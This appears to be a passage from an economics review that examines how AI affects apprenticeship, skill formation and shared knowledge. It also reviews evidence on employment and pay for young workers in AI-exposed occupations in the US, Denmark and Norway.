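In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo study the bargain between expert and apprentice mainly from the expert's side. Apprentices have no money and can't reliably promise to pay later, so they pay for training by doing work worth more than their wage. AI can now do much of that work almost for free. As Rayo puts it in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." But AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which makes training apprentices more attractive.

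In a simplified version of the model, an unpaid apprentice can leave at any time and earn whatever they can produce. To keep them, the expert has to teach gradually, so that finishing the apprenticeship is always worth at least as much as leaving. If people discount the future by 10% a year, the apprentice's output has to grow by 10% a year.

The growth and the discounting cancel out, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert today, namely the apprentice's starting output. A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more such years, but the apprentice has to start at a lower level. The best choice for the expert is ten years, with the apprentice starting at 1/*e* of a graduate's output, or about 37%. (The constant *e*, Euler's number, is about 2.718.)

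AI interferes with the training only if it can already do work at the apprentice's starting level. The expert then has to start the apprentice at a level above the AI's, which shortens the training. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

| | AI's output | Graduate's yearly output | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the expert today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 100 | – | 10.0 | 368 |
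| AI does simple work | 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 6.9 | 347 |
| AI does most work | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| AI also helps graduates | 80 | 160 | 2.00 | 6.9 | 555 |
| AI helps graduates more | 80 | 240 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 883 |

If taking on an apprentice costs the expert $200,000, training survives in every case except the third. Garicano and Rayo prove that training is always at least as profitable as before AI if a graduate produces more than *e* times as much as a beginner who can just outperform AI. If the graduate produces less than that, training may be less profitable than before, though the fourth case shows that it isn't always.

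In the model, today's experts lose some of the income they get from apprentices when training gets shorter, but they gain if AI makes their own work more productive. Apprentices who still find a place reach full pay sooner, after about two years instead of ten in the third case. If training collapses, the next generation has no apprenticeships. Today's experts might then earn more for a while because they have fewer successors, although the model doesn't cover this.

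Rayo suggests that apprentices could repay firms by working for less after their training, or governments could provide grants or loans. He would prefer that universities teach broad principles, so that graduates start out more useful than AI. That would shift some of the cost of training from firms to students and taxpayers.

### When no single firm can protect learning

In Garicano and Rayo's model, an apprentice and an expert continue training whenever it is worthwhile for the two of them together. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, study a problem that no such pair could solve. Workers learn from the tasks they do, and how fast they learn depends on how many tasks the whole industry leaves to people. One firm's decision to automate hardly changes that speed, so firms ignore its effect on learning.

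In their model, AI does entry-level tasks and helps managers create new ones. If people learn enough from their work, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads managers to create more tasks, so workers learn faster and become better managers, who create still more. In the other, cheaper AI mainly takes over the remaining entry-level tasks, and learning falls towards zero.

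Beginners earn higher wages in the state with little learning, which gives firms a reason to automate more. But people there earn less over their lifetimes because they bring less skill to the better-paid management jobs, so rising starting pay is not necessarily a good sign for beginners.

A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging the creation of new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing profits from automation and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate. A tax office would then have to distinguish automation from the creation of new tasks, which would be hard when a firm uses the same software for both.

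### When reliance on AI erodes shared knowledge

Skills can also disappear because people stop contributing to shared knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a good decision needs: general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

When people study their own case, they also learn something general that others can use. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online. The programmer gains little from the post, so people contribute to general knowledge mostly as a by-product of solving their own problems. AI that gives good advice on each case removes much of the reason to study it, and the general knowledge that studying it would have produced is lost too.

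General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In the model, the stock in the next period is:

next stock = 1 / (1/(stock + new knowledge) + drift)

If the stock is 5, new knowledge is 5 and the drift is 0.1, the next stock is also 5. If AI advice cuts new knowledge to 2, the stock drops to 4.1 in the next period and eventually to about 3.6. The true fall is larger, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case, so they put in even less effort.

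The stock of general knowledge can fall to zero, at which point even excellent advice on individual cases is useless. This outcome is stable only if a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, which seems like a lot. If effort is less responsive, better AI advice still lowers the stock but doesn't eliminate it.

The model does not include wages, so its implications for pay are indirect. People today gain because they can ignore advice that would make their decisions worse. Future experts would have less general knowledge to apply, so their work would probably be worth less.

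The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow seems to fit the mechanism. Catrinescu (2026) reports in *The Capability Transfer* that programmers posted more than 200,000 questions a month there in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, though, and fewer public questions don't necessarily mean programmers know less.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in people's preferences. Older people can pass on what they know, and some people like learning for its own sake. The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues cite its contribution to designing new proteins. In an extension where AI does produce some, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero.

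In one model, limiting the accuracy of AI advice could make people better off in the long run. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This is hard to take seriously as a policy for something like medical advice, because patients would immediately get worse advice. The model's other remedy, making it easier for people to share what they learn, doesn't have this drawback.

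### Evidence on skill without the tool

The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that experts lose skills. According to Catrinescu, doctors working without AI at four centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before AI entered routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

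The fall is large enough to matter to patients, although the study had no comparison clinics. The doctors studied had already learned the skill, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

Controlled trials with learners have found both losses and gains from using AI. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on average in a test afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand.

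*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial that Bastani and colleagues reported in 2024, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with standard GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam than students who had not used AI. Students who practised with a version that gave hints instead of full answers did about as well as those without AI.

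Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with live classes in a Harvard physics course and found that students learned more with the tutor in less time. The tutor guided them one step at a time and didn't give away whole solutions.

There is some evidence that people learn from AI at work too. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents who had used the AI tool still worked faster when an outage stopped its suggestions than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned something from the tool, but the outages were not a planned experiment, and much of what the agents learned may have been useful phrases.

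These results suggest that people learn less when AI does the part of the work they need to practise, and can learn more when it makes them do that part. But the trials lasted from about an hour to a few months, and becoming an expert takes years. They also cannot test Ide's main mechanism, that beginners lose contact with good experts. For example, someone might learn a software library well from an AI tutor but never see how a senior engineer decides what not to build.

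### Could beginners learn in other ways?

An AI tutor that works in a physics course might also help to train lawyers and engineers. Practice doesn't have to be paid work, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of law students in mock trials. As AI takes over the simple work that used to pay for training, people will need to set aside time for practice, and somebody will have to pay for that time. Cheap AI simulations would reduce the cost of the practice itself, but learners would still need an income.

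Firms could also redesign junior jobs. Catrinescu models a firm in which AI first reduces the need for juniors and later increases it, because juniors with AI can take over tasks that used to need seniors. The junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. However, juniors can become seniors only by practising on work that AI does not cover, and that work keeps shrinking. A firm that doesn't deliberately give juniors some of that work eventually has plenty of juniors but too few seniors, and loses 9% of its output by 2050. These figures depend heavily on how fast AI learns seniors' skills, which Catrinescu acknowledges nobody has measured.

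The third reply is that some skills will no longer be needed. If AI is always available during a colonoscopy and finds more growths than a doctor does, it may not matter much that doctors find fewer without it. Ide's 2025 model partly supports this view. In the model, once an economy has lost its tacit skills, cheaper machines only help, because it has none left to lose.

Ide doubts that AI will make human expertise entirely obsolete, because people still need judgment to tell whether AI's work is good enough. That judgment may be the hardest skill to preserve, since people have mostly acquired it by doing the work themselves. Losing it would do little harm if AI became so reliable that nobody needed to check it. But if AI remains slightly unreliable for decades, firms will need people who can catch its mistakes after they have stopped training such people.

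## What hiring, employment and pay data show

If firms are training fewer future experts, young people should be getting fewer jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful, and US payroll records show that they are. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers in total. It follows a fixed set of these firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026.

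### Young workers on US payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into fifths by the Eloundou index of AI exposure. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap is widening. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from comparisons within firms and are not part of the same series.)

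Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. There is also no sign of mass job loss. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations.

The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, but firms cut hiring of young workers more in exposed jobs. Atkinson and Yamco also find, in the January 2026 Dallas Fed note *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, that employment falls with exposure only among younger workers. They infer that AI has had only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate. According to Davis, Atkinson attributes the fall to new entrants struggling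 to find work rather than to layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. Anthropic sorts the conversations by task and by whether the person hands the task to the AI or works on it with the AI. Where handing tasks over is one standard deviation more common, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 is about 10 percentage points lower. The difference shrinks to 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and nearly disappears after 40. Where working with the AI is more common, employment of people over 40 grows slightly faster.

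This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because it is hard to see why interest rates would hurt young people mainly in jobs whose tasks people hand to Claude. The evidence is still imperfect because conversations count towards occupations based on their subject, so a student's request for code counts towards programming.

### Rival explanations

ChatGPT appeared eight months after the US central bank began raising interest rates and just after a pandemic hiring boom. Critics objected to the payroll study as soon as its first version came out in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

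To test the alternatives, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms they can follow back to 2018. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
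|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The margin of error is about 7 points either way without adjustments and 11 points with all three, so chance could explain the fully adjusted gap.

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, but the measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected software firms and banks. The timing is more convincing, since the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. *You're (not) Hired* finds that highly exposed industries are, on average, not particularly sensitive to surprise changes in interest rates. It also finds that when ChatGPT came out, employers abruptly cut back on replacing young workers who left, compared with older workers in the same industries.

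**Over-hiring.** During the pandemic boom, employment of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, more than reversing the boom and leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

Firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people because beginners may be harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method, as closely as they could, to payroll data and still found the link. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job adverts. The link also appears among jobs that cannot be done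 from home, where the more exposed include bank tellers and receptionists.

The adjustment for education matters most, but its meaning is unclear. It removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces what universities teach, whereas it removes a rival explanation if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. The true gap could reasonably be anywhere between 9 and 18 points. Poor university preparation cannot fully explain the gap, because AI-exposed jobs with few graduates have also lost young workers.

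Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth under each of five other exposure indices. This result therefore depends less on the choice of index than some of the findings on schooling and experience do.

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points by 2024, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data over the same period. The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points, but disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people gaining in exposed jobs. The gap looks real in offices, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain.

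Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts around past recessions, before generative AI existed, which makes the recent gap harder to attribute to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public employment records by industry to measure how far young workers in exposed industries have fallen behind young workers elsewhere, then subtracts the same figure for older workers. The result is −17.8 log points between 2022 and the end of 2025, compared with −16.8 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −19.3 for 2008–2009.

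Industries that score high on AI exposure seem to be ones where young people always lose ground in bad times. In earlier downturns, older workers in those industries lost jobs too, but recently their employment has held up. Meng and Chen find that the recent gap is unusually large for a period without a recession. They conclude that young people's access to exposed jobs has weakened, but that the data cannot show that AI is the cause. Their estimate from household survey data is fragile, since it shrinks from −12.7 log points to −2.0 when every combination of occupation and state is weighted equally.

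### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help separate its effects from those of interest rates and the pandemic, which affected both groups. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) follows 281,111 US firms through LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the firms had done so by March 2025, but they employ 16% of the people in the sample.

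In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. Within the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued on the same path. The fall in junior jobs came mostly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data, and was concentrated in exposed occupations.

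The adopters are about five times as large as other firms, and half of them are in professional services or information. Hosseini and Lichtinger account for these differences by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm and letting each group's trend vary by industry. The estimate stays at about 9%. They also find no sign that juniors at adopters are more sensitive to interest rates.

However, the fall began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon and wanted to avoid layoffs later. If so, some of the fall could reverse if those expectations were wrong. The timing is more plausible in a second analysis, which measures time from each firm's first advert for an AI specialist. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after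 the advert and is down 8% after two years.

Even if the estimate is taken at face value, the loss is small relative to the whole labour market. Juniors are about 41% of staff at the typical adopter, so a 9% fall in junior jobs there is roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

Job adverts give some evidence of what AI replaced. At firms that adopted AI, tasks it can do became rarer in adverts for juniors but not in adverts for seniors. Senior tasks did not move into junior adverts, which counts against the hope that AI will let beginners do more advanced work, at least in the first two years. The estimates for juniors are only just distinguishable from chance.

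Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025) studied firms and tasks over a longer period, from 2010 to 2023. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, demand for labour fell where AI could do the work, but firms that became more productive expanded elsewhere, so total headcount hardly changed. Meng and Chen add that demand for an occupation falls less when AI affects only a few of its tasks, as one would expect if workers can switch to the others. Most of that period was before generative AI, so the study is better evidence of how firms adjust than of the effects of chatbots.

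Meng and Chen also cite Baird and colleagues (2026), who associate GitHub Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers, so firms that adopt AI do not always hire fewer beginners.

### Denmark and Norway

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers.

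People who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar people who did not, but they had earned more before chatbots existed, so the gap does not by itself show that chatbots raised their pay. Economists faced the same problem with computers in the 1980s. After ChatGPT's release, the earnings of users and non-users moved together, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same holds for people who use chatbots every day and those who say they save more than an hour a day.

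Young people's employment also fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, but chatbots could explain only a small part of the decline. The share of young workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a point at these workplaces. Chatbots could therefore explain at most 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the total.

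Of the chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, and up to 17% had new tasks, such as checking AI output.

Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, find small, statistically insignificant falls for young workers in exposed occupations in Norway. When they assume an earlier release date for ChatGPT, the estimated effects get larger for most age groups, which suggests that some of the decline began before ChatGPT's actual release. The French evidence looks more like the American evidence. Meng and Chen report that Palladino and colleagues (2026) find that firms hire fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed jobs and end fewer of their contracts.

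The Danish and American results on adopters may be compatible because they may reflect different uses of AI. When a workplace encourages staff to use a chatbot, the AI advises them. A firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its processes is more likely to want AI to do the work itself. Ide and Talamàs's distinction between advice-only and autonomous AI would predict fewer beginners only at the second kind of firm. This explanation is a guess, because neither study measures what the AI was allowed to do.

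Employers' expectations may also explain why the findings differ. If employers stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, firms that have not adopted it may cut back as much as firms that have. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would then understate the effect. Their data also end in December 2024, before coding agents were widespread, and the American payroll gap has kept widening since then.

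### Pay

In the payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed jobs for workers of any age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Young new hires started on similar pay whether or not their job was exposed, while older new hires started on slightly higher pay in exposed jobs.

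This conflicts with Azar and colleagues' finding that starting pay for junior positions fell by about 7.5% in highly exposed jobs, and with the losses for beginners that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found in survey data. The payroll records show what employers actually paid, whereas Azar and colleagues' figures are partly imputed. But the payroll study measures base pay, so it may miss changes in bonuses and overtime.

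Employers are often reluctant to change pay quickly, so they may adjust hiring first. In the hierarchy models, everyone has a job and the whole effect falls on pay, so a fall in pay that they predict could appear in the data as a fall in hiring. But if economists count either outcome as confirmation, the prediction becomes much harder to disprove.

According to Davis, average weekly pay in the US computer systems design industry rose by 16.7% between late 2022 and early 2026, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment in the industry fell by 5%. In the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, pay rose by 8.5% and employment fell by 1%. Across 205 occupations, however, he found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth.

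Part of the rise in average pay in computer systems design comes from employing fewer juniors, who earn less. Suppose a firm has 20 juniors on $30 an hour and 80 seniors on $60, for an average of $54. If it loses five juniors, employment falls by 5% and average pay rises by 2.3%, although nobody gets a raise. An effect of that size would account for about a quarter of the gap between the industry's pay growth and the national average. The rest could reflect higher pay for experienced workers or many factors unrelated to AI.

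### The top of the pay scale and the shape of firms

In the worked example, basic autonomous AI raises the best-paid person's earnings by 27%. This prediction is hard to test because most data on the highest earners are poor. ADP's base pay data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, and the US household survey does not report the exact pay of very high earners.

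Job adverts are an indirect measure of demand for workers. Berger and colleagues found that they shifted from entry-level to executive jobs after ChatGPT's release. Catrinescu reports more recent figures from the job site Indeed, where entry-level adverts in May 2026 were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior ones were 14.7% higher. But people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs, at 30%, which seems inconsistent with a severe shortage of experienced workers. Adverts have also become a less reliable measure of demand, because AI makes it easy to post one with little intention of hiring.

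Evidence on spans of control is thin. Ewens and Giroud find that US public firms cut layers of management after adopting AI, which suggests that the remaining managers support more people. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the number of juniors fell relative to seniors, which suggests smaller spans. Both could happen if firms cut middle managers and beginners together. But Hosseini and Lichtinger count anyone above junior level as senior, so their ratio is not a true span. Neither study counts AI agents, which can replace human workers on a solver's team in Ide and Talamàs's model.

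### Comparing the findings with the predictions

The table compares the main findings with three of the models. The entries for the two hierarchy models assume an AI that knows about as much as a routine worker did.

| Finding | Basic AI that works alone | AI that only advises | Expertise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people in exposed US jobs | Fits | Does not fit | Fits if AI takes the easy tasks |
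| Senior employment stays on its old path | Predicts a rise | Predicts a fall | Depends on the tasks |
| Base pay hardly changes | Does not fit | Fits roughly | Does not fit where jobs fall |
| Young lose most where people hand tasks to AI | Fits | Does not fit | Fits if those tasks are easy |
| Danish users' earnings do not change | Not a clear test | Fits roughly | Not a clear test |

**Basic autonomous AI** best explains the fall in beginners' jobs, but much else that the model predicts does not appear in the data. The model predicts that many workers will move into problem solving, with the share of solvers doubling in the worked case. In the data, seniors' employment grew no faster than before, and promotions of juniors at adopting firms rose only slightly. The timing also fits poorly, because the fall began in 2023, while the best agent could complete only 2.5% of real freelance projects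 as late as October 2025. Employers' expectations of more capable AI could explain the early fall, but the model does not include expectations.

The model with advice-only AI predicts more demand for the least knowledgeable workers and less for solvers. Weaker workers caught up in some trials, but US hiring of beginners has not risen overall, though the Copilot study points to an increase. The model fits the pay data better because, with AI at 0.425, it predicts that most people's pay changes by only a few per cent, which would be hard to detect.

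One Danish result also favours the idea that AI lets people into jobs that used to need more expertise. Humlum and Vestergaard find that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, especially in IT support and office work. They find no such pattern in teaching or accounting, which require years of formal training. Autor's argument about the middle class would predict both results, the second because of its warning about licensing. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. But chatbots may not have caused the moves, because people who change occupation often do so for better pay, and newcomers may find chatbots more useful.

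The expertise model predicts that pay and employment move in opposite directions when AI changes how much expertise a job needs. Computer systems design fits this, with higher pay and fewer jobs. Young software developers are a more specific test, because Autor and Thompson expected AI to take over the expert part of their work, which should lower pay and possibly add jobs. Instead, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between its late-2022 peak and September 2025, and for a while their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. The model predicts this pattern when a job becomes harder to enter. AI might have taken over the easy part of the work after all, or firms might have stopped hiring the lowest-paid developers, which raises average pay automatically. However, Klein Teeselink and Carey found that advertised pay fell for junior engineers, which supports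 the original forecast, so the evidence on pay conflicts even for Autor and Thompson's own example.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that small average changes in pay could also come from AI removing expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert tasks in others. That is possible, but then flat average pay cannot be evidence against the model.

The decline in jobs for beginners is also consistent with several other theories. If AI supplies codified knowledge, a graduate without experience has less to offer. If apprentices do simple work in return for training, AI makes them less profitable to take on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to test the role of codified knowledge by scoring occupations on how much of it they require. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more, and experienced people's employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered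 more. The result for tacit knowledge holds after adjusting for the share of graduates, but the result for codified knowledge does not.

Evidence on which beginners firms still hire could help distinguish between the theories. Xu and colleagues predict that firms will want more knowledgeable beginners when AI does junior tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that, at firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. If prestige is a fair guide to knowledge, the smaller losses among graduates of the most prestigious universities fit the prediction. The smaller losses among those from the least prestigious do not, perhaps because firms can pay them less.

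### The share of income that goes to employees

The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services in the country. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

Several of the models predict a fall in labor's share of income. In the worked case with basic autonomous AI and three agents per person, wages are 37% of income, and machine owners' share also rises in the expertise model's example. With advice-only AI, all income goes to workers rather than the owners of compute. The 49.6% figure would be evidence against advice-only AI only if AI had caused the fall. The share also moves with profits, rents and the mix of industries. A surge in profits at AI chip makers, for example,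 would lower it even if AI had not replaced any workers.

The figure also combines the pay of all workers, from surgeons to clerks, so it cannot show which of them gained. The models disagree mainly about how pay is divided among them.
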